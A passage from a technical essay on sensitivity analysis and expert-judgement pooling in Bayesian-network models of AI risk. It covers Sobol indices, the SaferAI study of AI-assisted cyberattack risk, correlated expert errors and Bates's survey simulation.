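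With 10,000 rows, the example network needs 70,000 runs, which is trivial for a model that consists of a few multiplications. Computing time becomes a concern when a single run is slow or the indices have to be precise. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so each extra decimal place takes a hundred times as many runs. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2021), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models*, say that each index usually takes between 10,000 and 100 million samples.

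A common way to reduce computation is to run the real model a limited number of times, fit a fast statistical approximation called an emulator, and sample from the emulator instead. In Francom and Nachtsheim's test, an emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave about the same Sobol indices as a direct method with two million runs, but the direct method was unreliable with only 1,000. However, Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli warned in 2021 that emulators often approximate Bayesian networks poorly.

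### Calculating the indices exactly

A Bayesian network doesn't need sampling, because its structure is known. The 2021 paper had already used that structure to calculate Sobol indices exactly, but for sensitivity to evidence. A node's index in that paper is the share of an outcome's variation that observing the node would explain. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses node indices of this kind to look for the variables that explain people's attitudes. In the example network, with every parameter at its base value, the node index for M is 0.11, but this doesn't show how much an error in the 0.2 would matter.

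In 2024, Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli extended the method to parameters by treating each uncertain entry as an extra parent node. For P(O), the analyst would add a parent of O whose states are the possible values of P(O), perhaps 0.10, 0.11 and so on up to 0.70. The new node's table is the second-order distribution. When the node is in state 0.45, O is true with probability 0.45. The ordinary algorithms for Bayesian networks can then handle uncertainty about P(O) in the same way as uncertainty about any other node.

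Extra parents make tables grow exponentially, though. H has two parents and three uncertain entries. If each new parent has 100 states, the table for H grows from 8 entries to 8 million. The method avoids writing this table out. Each row of the original table involves only one of the new parents, so the big table equals the original plus one correction for each uncertain entry, and each correction is a simple product that is zero everywhere outside its own row. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli store the pieces in a compressed format called a tensor train. (A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, as a table is an array with two.)

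The program then calculates the variances by joining two copies of the network, multiplying their outputs and averaging the product. If the copies share all the new nodes, the product is the squared output, and its average is used to calculate the total variance. If they share only the node for P(M), while every other parameter varies separately in each copy, the average is used to calculate the first-order index for P(M). The shared column in the Monte Carlo procedure works the same way, except that here the program sums over every combination instead of sampling some of them. This summing, called contraction, multiplies arrays together and adds up over the dimensions they share, just as an ordinary calculation in a Bayesian network sums out a variable. The answer is exact except for error from the grid spacing.

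In one example, Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli learned a network of 15 variables from 30,985 responses to a European survey about the COVID-19 pandemic, and made 55 of its 588 parameters uncertain. This gave one node 21 parents, 18 of them new. That node's full table would have had millions of entries at any reasonable spacing, but the whole compressed network needed only 12,783 numbers.

*Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (Nakamura, Nishino and Yasuda, 2026) presents a different exact method. It translates the network into a logical formula, compiles the formula into a compact circuit, and passes means and variances through the circuit. The user supplies only a mean and a variance for each parameter, and doesn't have to choose between a uniform, a PERT and a beta distribution. The method handled all 70 networks of true-or-false variables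 in a public collection, the largest with 122 variables. Calculating the variance took at most 0.025 seconds once the circuit existed, and the slowest network took about 10 seconds including compilation.

Nakamura and colleagues used the method to decide which parameters to collect more data on. Their example network models algal activity and has 43 parameters. They cut the variance of one parameter at a time to a tenth of its original value and recalculated the variance of the output. The most effective cut lowered the output variance from 0.0039 to 0.0029. Three of the five most effective parameters, including the best one, were outside the output node's own table, so a modeller who refined only that table would have missed them.

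This experiment is equivalent to measuring the total index. If a parameter's variance falls to a tenth while its mean stays the same, the output variance falls by a fraction equal to nine tenths of that parameter's total index. The drop from 0.0039 to 0.0029 is 26 per cent, which implies a total index of about 0.29. In the example network with uniform ranges, the same treatment of P(M) would remove 48 per cent of the output variance.

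For a conditional probability, the method gives only an approximation, based on how the output behaves near the average values. This approximation is likely to work well for parameters learned from plenty of data, but much less well for a disputed probability that ranges from 0.05 to 0.6.

### The 2024 study of eight networks

Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli also compared Sobol indices with sensitivity values on the survey network and seven networks from earlier research. The eight networks had 11 to 70 variables and 183 to 3,741 parameters. In each run, they picked an output at random and calculated every sensitivity value. In each row where all the sensitivity values were above zero, they made the entry with the highest sensitivity value uncertain, giving it a beta distribution with its mean at the base value and a variance of 0.02. They did this five times for each network and averaged the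 results.

| Network | Variables | Uncertain entries | Largest interaction | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 37 | 7 | 0.022 | 0.4 |
| crisis | 21 | 18 | 0.022 | 0.6 |
| child | 20 | 25 | 0.020 | 1.4 |
| covid-measures | 15 | 76 | 0.064 | 13.4 |
| hailfinder | 56 | 8 | 0.084 | 0.4 |
| hepar2 | 70 | 28 | 0.150 | 3.1 |
| insurance | 27 | 32 | 0.018 | 2.7 |
| sachs | 11 | 16 | 0.032 | 0.7 |

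"Largest interaction" is the biggest gap between any parameter's total and first-order indices. It was small in most of these networks, which suggests that first-order indices often capture most of a parameter's influence. The example network, where it is 0.12, would be near the top of the table. Its ranges are wide, and its main route to harm multiplies three uncertain numbers. Attack chains and other AI risk models also tend to multiply uncertain numbers.

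The preprint's more striking claim is that Sobol indices and sensitivity values often disagree. For the survey network, it reports a rank correlation of only 0.51 between sensitivity values and first-order indices. But the correlation should be 1, because the study's design meets all four conditions of the rule derived above: the network has no evidence entered, the parameters are independent with one uncertain entry per row, the means are at the base values, and the variances are equal.

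The details conflict with the rule too. The output of the survey network is the probability that a respondent expects serious economic consequences for their country. In the preprint's table of results, the most important parameter is the probability that a certain group found lockdown hard to cope with. Its sensitivity value is 0.0013, so moving it from 0 to 1 with the others at their base values would change the output by about an eighth of a percentage point. Yet the table attributes 56 per cent of the variance to it, and 13 per cent to the second parameter, whose sensitivity value is 80 times as large. In the preprint's text, the most important parameter is a different one, with a sensitivity value of 0.207.

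Another example from the same network cannot be right, regardless of the labels. The preprint reports that the probability of young people relying on radio for news has a sensitivity value of 0.161 but Sobol indices below 0.0015, and concludes that the parameter is virtually irrelevant. By the rule, the numerator of its Sobol index is 0.161² × 0.02 = 0.00052. For the index to be below 0.0015, the output's variance would have to be above 0.34. But the variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, which it reaches when the probability is 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

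Mislabelled rows might explain the first conflict, and a numerical error could explain both. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli published the paper in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* in May 2025, and its abstract still says that the two kinds of measure can differ significantly. That is true in general, as the example network shows, but the preprint's rankings are not good evidence for it. Anyone who wants to cite the rankings should first check the journal's tables or rerun the analysis.

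The encoding of uncertain entries as parents follows from the definition of a Bayesian network, so the conflict doesn't affect it. The measured run times still show that the calculation is practical. The interaction figures are less reliable, because they depend on the same first-order indices that look wrong. The study also reports gaps of up to 0.45 between a total index and a sensitivity value, but these gaps mean little even if the numbers are correct, because a total index is a share of variance and a sensitivity value is a slope. In the example network, the gap for P(H without M) is 0.79, although both numbers are correct.

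The fixed variance of 0.02 seriously limits the design's use in AI risk modelling. A beta distribution with that variance cannot have a mean below about 0.0204, so the design cannot include a parameter such as P(H without M), whose base value is 0.01. Means just above the limit produce implausible distributions. For one of the study's parameters, with a base value of 0.021, the beta distribution puts over 97 per cent of its weight below 0.01 and nearly 2 per cent above 0.99, which describes somebody who thinks the event is either almost impossible or almost certain. Rare events need a variance that shrinks with the mean, or a distribution fitted to what an expert said.

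The method also has two limits, which Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli acknowledge. First, it accepts only one uncertain entry per row, because the entries in a row must add up to one and so cannot vary independently. For a node with three or more states, the analyst therefore has to choose which entry to treat as uncertain and adjust the others by proportional covariation. Second, it assumes that parameters in different rows and tables are independent, which is false if the experts' errors all lean the same way.

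### Shapley effects

The Shapley effect is one proposed way to handle dependent parameters. It uses the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. If we learned the parameters one after another, each new value would explain a further share of the output's variance, and the size of that share would depend on which parameters came before it. A parameter's Shapley effect is its average share over all possible orders.

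When the parameters are independent, Shapley effects split each interaction equally among the parameters involved. In the example network with uniform ranges, the Shapley effects are 0.47 for P(M), 0.18 for P(O), 0.30 for P(H given M and O), 0.04 for P(H given M without O) and 0.01 for P(H without M). Each lies between the parameter's first-order and total Sobol indices. Together they add up to 1, so a reader can treat each as a share of the output variance, which neither kind of Sobol index allows when parameters interact.

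Francom and Nachtsheim note that Shapley effects still add up to the total variance when inputs are dependent, whereas the usual Sobol decomposition no longer holds. Shapley effects take much more computation, because they need the variance explained by every subset of the parameters. Five parameters have 32 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. With dependent inputs, the analyst must also draw some parameters from their distribution given the values of others, which can be difficult. Hirono and Goda (2026), in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*, do this sampling with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws from a difficult distribution by taking a long random walk through it. Their method is for models in general. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli list Shapley values for the entries of a Bayesian network as future work.

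Shapley effects also become harder to interpret when inputs are dependent. As Hirono and Goda explain, they combine an input's effect in the model with its statistical dependence on other inputs. In the example network, the audit's false-alarm rate has no influence on P(H) before somebody sees the audit's result. But if experts who give a high P(M) also tend to give a high false-alarm rate, learning the false-alarm rate would give information about P(M), and the false-alarm rate would receive a positive Shapley effect. An analyst who improved the audit for that reason would spend money on a parameter that cannot change P(H).

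## What did global measures find in models of AI-assisted cyberattacks?

Researchers led by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, built nine Bayesian networks of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They published the results, including Borgonovo's delta for all nine networks, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* in December 2025. Each network estimates the annual harm from one type of attack, so its output is a sum of money instead of a probability.

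### Four factors

Every network multiplies four factors:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

In the study's most fully documented scenario, gangs of about ten people break into businesses with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom. If the gangs have no AI assistance, the best guesses give 10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

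Very little of this comes from direct counts. To estimate the number of gangs at 10, the researchers assumed that 700 groups rent ransomware from its developers and that about 200 of them are gangs of the right size. They multiplied that 200 by the shares that attack firms of this size (40 per cent), that both steal and encrypt data (40 per cent) and that get in through a software vulnerability (29 per cent). Different guesses at the shares gave a range of 1 to 40 gangs.

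The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances that its steps succeed. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does. Nine steps can fail in this scenario. Their chances of success range from 50 per cent (getting malicious code to run) to 90 per cent (steps such as collecting the data), which gives the whole attack a 6.4 per cent chance of success.

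A cybersecurity expert reviewed each set of baseline figures. Murray and colleagues tested whether one reviewer would notice mistakes by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but an expert can reject a planted error without knowing the right value.

### Benchmark scores as root nodes

The networks represent the AI's hacking ability with two root nodes, one for each of two tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Each node's state is the hardest task from that test that the AI can solve.

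Each factor that AI might change has one of these nodes as its parent, and the factor's table holds a separate distribution for each of the parent's states. For each state, experts estimate the factor's value assuming that the corresponding task is the hardest the AI can solve. Setting a benchmark node to a harder task therefore shifts several factors at once.

The study reports two settings. "State of the art" represents the best AI of October 2025, and "saturated" represents an AI that can solve the hardest tasks the researchers selected.

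Converting a real test result into a single state was awkward, because AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so the network treats the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, although it had solved only two of those and three harder ones.

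Some factors are also poorly matched to their benchmarks. The chance that a victim pays has Cybench as its parent because some of Cybench's puzzles involve cryptography, and strong encryption might help in ransom negotiations. Many of the experts found it hard to estimate the chance of payment from Cybench results.

### Nine experts and five personas

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine experts worked only on the small-business ransomware scenario. It has ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert gave 50 best guesses with ranges, then revised them after a group discussion.

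The experts disagreed partly about what limits attackers now. If a lack of technical skill keeps new gangs out, AI could let many more in. Some experts thought it was harder to be accepted by a ransomware supplier, and one supplier had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is excellent at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom.

An expert whose best guess is far from the others' has a reason to give a wider range. To test whether the experts did this, the researchers correlated the width of each expert's ranges with how far that expert's best guesses were from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for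 a world without AI, and another gave the same figure at every level of AI ability.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. They compared its answers with those of the real experts on the ransomware scenario. Its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower.

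Because the factors multiply, large gaps in two quantities change the result far more than small gaps in five probabilities. Five probabilities that are each 6 per cent lower reduce the result by 27 per cent, while two quantities that are each 70 per cent lower reduce it by 91 per cent, a factor of 11. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, because no data connect benchmark scores to real attacks.

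The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps only because all five were the same language model. They sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones.

### Where AI raised the estimated risk

With the AI of October 2025, the estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios:

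| Attacker | Target and method | Change in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small firms, phishing and altered invoices | up (the largest rise) |
| One to three criminals | Small organisations, data theft with bought passwords | up |
| One to three criminals | Small firms, phishing for passwords to sell | up |
| Gang | Banks and retailers, flooding a service with traffic | up |
| Gang | Small firms, ransomware | up |
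| Gang | Large firms, ransomware | down |
| State-level group | Regional power company, sabotage | up |
| State-level group | Large power company, sabotage | up |
| Top state unit | Weapons contractor, espionage | down |

In the saturated setting, the estimates were higher again.

The two falls probably don't show that AI makes these attacks less dangerous for victims. The simulated experts sometimes argued that clumsy AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For example, a PERT distribution for the number of gangs with a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40 has a mean of 13.5. If an expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the mean drops by about a quarter, to 10.

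The upper tails also matter for the human estimates. The study measures the effect of AI by dividing the mean risk with AI by the mean risk without it. For the human experts, the mean risk with AI was above the 75th percentile of its distribution, so a minority of very high values strongly influenced the ratio.

### Which factor causes the spread?

The researchers calculated Borgonovo's delta, the average shift in the output's distribution once a factor is known, for all four factors. They found that no single factor was enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and concluded that all four contribute similarly. That conclusion doesn't follow, because one factor could contribute several times as much as another and still leave most of the spread unexplained.

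The published percentiles for small-business ransomware, which come from the simulated experts, allow a rough check. The factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and if the factors are independent, the variances of those logarithms also add. If the distributions have similar shapes on a logarithmic scale, each variance is proportional to the square of ln(95th percentile / 5th percentile).

For the number of gangs with the AI of October 2025, the ratio is 57.8 / 3.7 = 15.6, and its squared logarithm is 7.5. The squared logarithms for all four factors add up to 28.1, so the number of gangs accounts for about 27 per cent of the variance. This calculation uses the cost of recovery as a proxy for damage, because recovery makes up about four fifths of the damage.

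| Factor | Range, October 2025 AI | Share of variance | Range, saturated | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.4% to 15% | 45% | 1.3% to 18% | 33% |
| Number of gangs | 3.7 to 58 | 27% | 5.1 to 64 | 31% |
| Attempts per gang | 71 to 588 | 16% | 72 to 712 | 26% |
| Damage per success | $0.28m to $1.84m | 13% | $0.38m to $1.53m | 10% |

The approximation works well in this case. The published range for total risk with the AI of October 2025 is $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. The squared natural logarithm of the ratio between those two figures is 28.0, almost the same as the sum for the factors.

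By this calculation, the chance of success contributes more than three times as much variance as damage does in the first setting, and about as much as the number of gangs does in the second. Such differences look smaller when measured by delta. For example, if the logarithms are normally distributed, variance shares of 45 and 13 per cent correspond to deltas of about 0.28 and 0.12.

Repeating the same calculation for the nine steps of the attack shows that three of them account for more than nine tenths of the variance in the chance of success: getting into the network, running malicious code and gaining administrator rights. The range for running malicious code is 10 to 92 per cent. A modeller who could research only one part of this scenario would do well to start there.

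Multiplying the best guesses for each step is a poor way to estimate the overall chance of success. With the AI of October 2025, the most likely values for the nine steps multiply to 11 per cent, but the most likely value for the overall chance of success in the simulation is 1.6 per cent, because a low value for any one step lowers the whole product.

### Shapley attribution

The SaferAI researchers also used Shapley's rule to divide up the change in mean risk from the baseline to the AI-assisted case. This differs from the Shapley effects described earlier, which divide the output's variance among the parameters.

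Suppose that AI multiplies the four factors by 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, so that the risk grows by a factor of 3.96. Measured in dollars, the contribution of the doubled factor depends on when it changes. On a baseline of $100 million, it adds $100 million if it changes first and $198 million if it changes last. On a logarithmic scale it adds ln 2 = 0.693 at any point, so averaging over all the possible orders makes no difference. Each factor's share is just the logarithm of its own multiplier divided by the total:

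| Multiplier | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 29% |
| 1.2 | 0.182 | 13% |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 7% |

These shares don't measure uncertainty. If everyone were sure that AI would double the number of attackers, that factor could receive half of the attribution but add nothing to the spread in the estimated change. If AI might either halve or double a factor, its mean multiplier could be 1. The factor would then receive no attribution, even though learning its value might narrow the estimate more than learning any other.

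If AI lowers a factor, that factor's share is negative, and the study divides by the sum of the absolute values. For example, multipliers of 2 and 0.8 give shares of 76 and −24 per cent. The absolute values of the shares always add up to 100 per cent, whether the risk has grown tenfold or hardly changed, so a large share in one scenario can represent a smaller effect than a small share in another.

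The attributions showed no consistent pattern across the nine scenarios. The factor that drove the increase in one scenario often contributed little, or even negatively, in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver because, according to the simulated experts, more attacks would need more infrastructure and attract the police.

Simulated and human experts, however, differ most in their estimates of quantities. Suppose that in the example above the multiplier of 2 is for the chance of success and the multiplier of 1.5 is for the number of attackers. If the simulated multiplier for the number of attackers is 70 per cent lower than the human one, the human multiplier is 5. Using 5 instead of 1.5 would raise the share for the number of attackers from 29 to 62 per cent and lower the share for the chance of success from 50 to 27 per cent.

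The researchers recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but believe the results can help with relative judgments, such as which risks to prioritise. The example shows that relative judgments can also be fragile. A ranking that places a quantity below a probability needs human estimates before anyone acts on it.

### What stayed the same in every run

All of these results depend on the assumed structure of the networks. Because every step must succeed, an attack that fails at the last step is counted as harmless, although the victim still has to clean up. In the baseline ransomware scenario, 21 per cent of attempts gain administrator rights and 6.4 per cent succeed completely. If each attack that failed between those two points cost the victim $65,000, a tenth of the normal recovery cost, total harm would be about 18 per cent higher.

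The networks also have no arrow from the chance of success to the number of attackers. If AI doubled the chance of success and this attracted 50% more attackers, the risk would triple, but the network would show only a doubling unless the experts' estimates already included the new attackers. The networks also keep defences fixed and give attackers full access to the AI's abilities, with no limits from its developers' safeguards.

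*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* did not test how its results would change if the benchmarks were assigned to factors differently. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. The paper suggests that BountyBench may be more relevant to the factors assigned to it, or that the five tasks chosen from it may cover a wider range of difficulty. If the second explanation is right, some factors look more responsive to AI only because of the tasks selected. The number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the three most uncertain steps all have BountyBench as their parent, while damage has Cybench.

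The benchmark settings date from October 2025, and the best AI systems have improved considerably since then, so the "state of the art" results are out of date. Even at the time, they probably understated what AI could do, because the public BountyBench results did not include the newest systems. An analyst can update the networks with new scores without questioning the experts again, but only until an AI can solve the hardest task in each table. After that, further progress would not change the estimated risk, which is why Murray and colleagues wanted benchmarks on which the best systems still scored well below the maximum.

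## What happens when errors are correlated and experts fall into camps?

The global measures in the last two sections mostly assume that errors in different parameters are independent. Independent errors tend to cancel, so this assumption can make a conclusion look much more certain than it is. It also hides camps, which are groups of experts whose estimates differ from those of other experts in the same direction on nearly every parameter.

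### Why independent errors cancel

A total of six terms, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, has a mean of 6μ whether or not the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, their variances add up to 6σ², so the total has a standard deviation of √6 × σ, or about 2.45σ. If the errors are perfectly correlated, so that all six terms are too high or too low together, the standard deviations add up to 6σ. The spread relative to the mean is therefore smaller by a factor of √6 when the errors are independent.

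Most real cases are in between. If every pair of terms has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is 6σ² × (1 + 5ρ).

| Correlation between any two terms | Standard deviation of the total | Share of the fully correlated spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.45σ | 41% |
| 0.2 | 3.46σ | 58% |
| 0.5 | 4.58σ | 76% |
| 1 | 6σ | 100% |

Adding more terms doesn't remove a shared error. With a correlation of 0.2, the share in the last column never falls below 45 per cent, however many terms there are. The bowtie model's interval for losing control of AI was so narrow mainly because the draws were independent.

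Errors in a chain of probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add, and the same rule applies on a logarithmic scale. Six steps with a probability of 0.5 each give a product of 0.016. If a typical error multiplies or divides each step's probability by 1.5, independent errors typically change the product by a factor of 2.7, which gives a range of 0.006 to 0.042. If the six errors are perfectly correlated, the factor is 11 and the range is 0.0014 to 0.18.

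Shared errors can also change the mean. For any two uncertain quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

where the covariance is positive if high values of x tend to come with high values of y. With uniform ranges and independent draws, P(H) in the example network has a mean of 0.096 and a standard deviation of 0.061. If every parameter is instead always the same fraction of the way up its range, the mean rises to 0.135 and the standard deviation doubles to 0.122. The ranges themselves are the same in both calculations.

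### Where shared errors come from

One source of correlated errors is shared evidence. If a popular benchmark exaggerates what AI systems can do, everyone who relies on it will err in the same direction, and asking more of them won't correct the error. When any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n experts is only as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twelve experts are as informative as about 1.8 independent experts, and even a much larger panel can't be more informative than two.

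A worldview can affect many parameters at once. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), an article from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, describes "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster they have been warned about. Somebody with this bias would probably overestimate both the chance that oversight fails and the harm that follows. The article also discusses a forecasting exercise in which superforecasters and AI safety specialists agreed on many predictions about future AI but still disagreed about the risk after discussing it. The article suggests that the superforecasters were sceptical of the arguments in general. That attitude could lower every probability in a chain, even if the sceptic can't point to a flaw in any one step.

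The third source of correlated errors is having a single analyst set all the numbers, as Carlsmith did for his six premises. The analyst's passing mood can shift every number at once. The same problem arises when one language model simulates all the experts, as in the cyberattack study.

### Two camps in the example network

Now let the experts on the example network form two camps of equal size. The doubters put all five parameters at the bottom of their ranges, which gives a P(H) of 0.002. The worried camp puts them all at the top, which gives 0.43. An analyst who wants one number can combine these beliefs in several ways:

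| What the analyst combines | Method | P(H) |
|---|---|---|
| The camps' conclusions | Average | 0.21 |
| The camps' inputs | Average | 0.096 |
| The camps' inputs | Geometric mean of the odds | 0.048 |
| The camps' conclusions | Geometric mean of the odds | 0.036 |
| The camps' conclusions | Geometric mean of the probabilities | 0.03 |

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. The highest answer is more than seven times the lowest, even though the camps' beliefs are the same in every row.

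Averaging the inputs first gives a much lower answer than averaging the conclusions because it discards which estimates came from the same people. The doubters put the probability that misalignment and failed oversight occur together at 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, the worried camp puts it at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the average is 0.21. Averaging the inputs gives 0.325 for misalignment and 0.4 for failed oversight, and their product is 0.13. The difference of 0.08 is the covariance between the two estimates, which arises because the same people gave high values for both.

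The choice between 0.21 and 0.096 depends on whether a camp that is right about one parameter, such as misalignment, is more likely to be right about others, such as oversight. The answer is 0.21 if one camp must be right about everything, and 0.096 if being right about one parameter gives no information about the others. Someone who gives these two possibilities equal weight gets about 0.155.

A modeller can build the first possibility into the network by adding a node that represents which camp is right, with arrows to M, O and H. Evidence about one part of the dispute then affects the others. If investigators find that the system is misaligned, the probability that the worried camp is right rises from 0.5 to 0.92, and the probability that oversight fails rises from 0.4 to 0.65 without any direct evidence about oversight.

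### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Pooling methods are mostly versions of two rules. A linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights add up to one. A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to one. For a true-or-false event with equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

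The geometric means of the two camps' conclusions need rescaling because they don't add up to 1. They are 0.028 for harm and 0.757 for no harm, which total 0.785. Dividing 0.028 by 0.785 gives the 0.036 in the table.

Linear pools are sensitive to high outliers. If one expert in ten puts a risk at 99 per cent, the average is at least 9.9 per cent, whatever the other nine say. When the risk is small, logarithmic pools are more sensitive than linear pools to low outliers. If nine experts say 10 per cent and the tenth says one in a million, the linear pool is 9 per cent and the logarithmic pool is 3.4 per cent. If the tenth says zero and nobody says 100 per cent, the logarithmic pool is zero.

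The two rules also respond differently to evidence. Suppose an audit warning multiplies the odds of misalignment by six for the two groups that put P(M) at 0.05 and 0.6. The logarithmic pool gives 0.63 whether the analyst pools the estimates before or after updating on the warning. With the linear pool, the order matters. Pooling first gives 0.325, which the warning raises to 0.74. Updating first gives 0.24 and 0.9, which average 0.57.

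The lower figure, 0.57, leaves out some of the evidence. The worried group gave the warning a probability of 0.4, and the other group gave it 0.125, so the warning is also evidence that the worried group is right. If the analyst changes the groups' weights in proportion to those probabilities, the average of 0.24 and 0.9 rises from 0.57 to 0.74. Anyone who uses a linear pool should therefore revise the weights as evidence arrives.

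Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean of the odds because it has done better than the ordinary average in some large comparisons of forecasts. One proponent recommends it for combining the forecasts of well-informed peers, but prefers the ordinary average for combining models whose assumptions can't all be true. Camps with incompatible worldviews are closer to the second case. The comparisons also used questions whose answers could later be checked, so it is unclear how well their results apply to unprecedented catastrophes.

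### Drawing from one expert at a time

In a simulation, the analyst can preserve the camps by drawing all the parameters from one expert at a time:

1. Pick an expert at random, in proportion to the experts' weights.
2. Take every parameter from that expert. If the expert gave ranges, draw from that expert's own distributions.
3. Run the network and record both the result and the expert.
4. Repeat.

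With the two camps, half the runs give a P(H) of 0.002 and half give 0.43. The average is 0.21, and the two clusters make the dispute easy to see.

If the analyst instead picks a camp separately for each parameter, there are 32 equally likely combinations, only two of which match what anyone believes. The mean falls to 0.096, the median is 0.043, and three quarters of the runs are below 0.1. A reader of this result might think the experts agreed on a moderate risk.

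Drawing from one expert at a time also has a weakness, because it assumes that one member of the panel is right about everything, or at least that the combinations of beliefs on the panel match the combinations that could be true. If research established that P(M) was 0.6, the simulation would keep only the worried camp's runs and P(H) would rise to 0.43, whereas with separate draws it would rise only to 0.16. A camp that has been right about misalignment probably deserves more trust on oversight, but not complete trust. The method also needs a complete set of answers from each expert, which small panels often don't supply.

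### Bates's simulation

Bates used separate draws from real survey answers in an essay posted under the pseudonym Froolow. The essay was an entry in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making body. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent if people build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities across most tasks). It regarded 3 per cent as low enough to require a major change in its plans.

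The survey had 42 respondents from online communities interested in AI risk, and 14 of them described themselves as experts. Its questions followed Carlsmith's chain, except that they were conditional on AGI having already been invented and included a separate step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately told an AI to cause. The average answers for the six steps ranged from 57 to 97 per cent, and their product was 18.7 per cent. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2 per cent.

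To include the uncertainty, Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the odds was 1.6 per cent. About 51 per cent of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3 per cent, and around 5 per cent had a risk of 50 per cent or more.

Low answers can lower the product more than high answers can raise it, because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. Four draws of 60 per cent and one of 10 per cent multiply to about 1.3 per cent, and a sixth draw of 100 per cent leaves the product unchanged.

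The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of other civilisations when there seem to be so many places where they could arise. If a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none. Uncertainty about the inputs can therefore make it unsurprising that we see no other civilisations, even when the average is high.

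AI risk differs from the Fermi paradox, where the question is how likely it is that the number of other civilisations is zero. Carlsmith's chain produces the probability of an event, and when that probability is uncertain, its average is the probability of the event. For example, if there is a 40 per cent chance that a candidate's probability of winning is 70 per cent, and a 60 per cent chance that it is 45 per cent, the candidate's overall probability of winning is 55 per cent.

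### Did the uncertainty lower the risk?

When inputs are independent, their covariance is zero and the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Widening the inputs' distributions without changing their means can lower the median and geometric mean of the product, but it doesn't change the expected probability.

The essay's data confirm this. The ordinary average of the 5,000 simulated risks was 9.65 per cent, and the product of the ordinary averages for the six steps was 9.74 per cent. The small gap probably comes from questions that some respondents skipped. The 18.7 per cent figure is higher because it is the product of geometric means of odds, which give an answer of 99.9 per cent much more influence than one of 99 per cent. The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent therefore has two parts. Using ordinary averages for the six steps halves the figure, and summarising the simulated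 worlds by a geometric mean then divides it by six.

Readers of the essay quickly objected to the geometric mean. One pointed out that 7.6 per cent of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35 per cent. Those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, which is more than the geometric mean of 1.6 per cent.

Another reader described a bet. You win $80 if two coins both land heads and lose $20 otherwise. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2 or 98 per cent of the time, each rate being equally likely. Your chance of winning is either 1 or 49 per cent. The average of these is 25 per cent, which gives an expected gain of $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 per cent, which would make the bet look like an expected loss of about $11.

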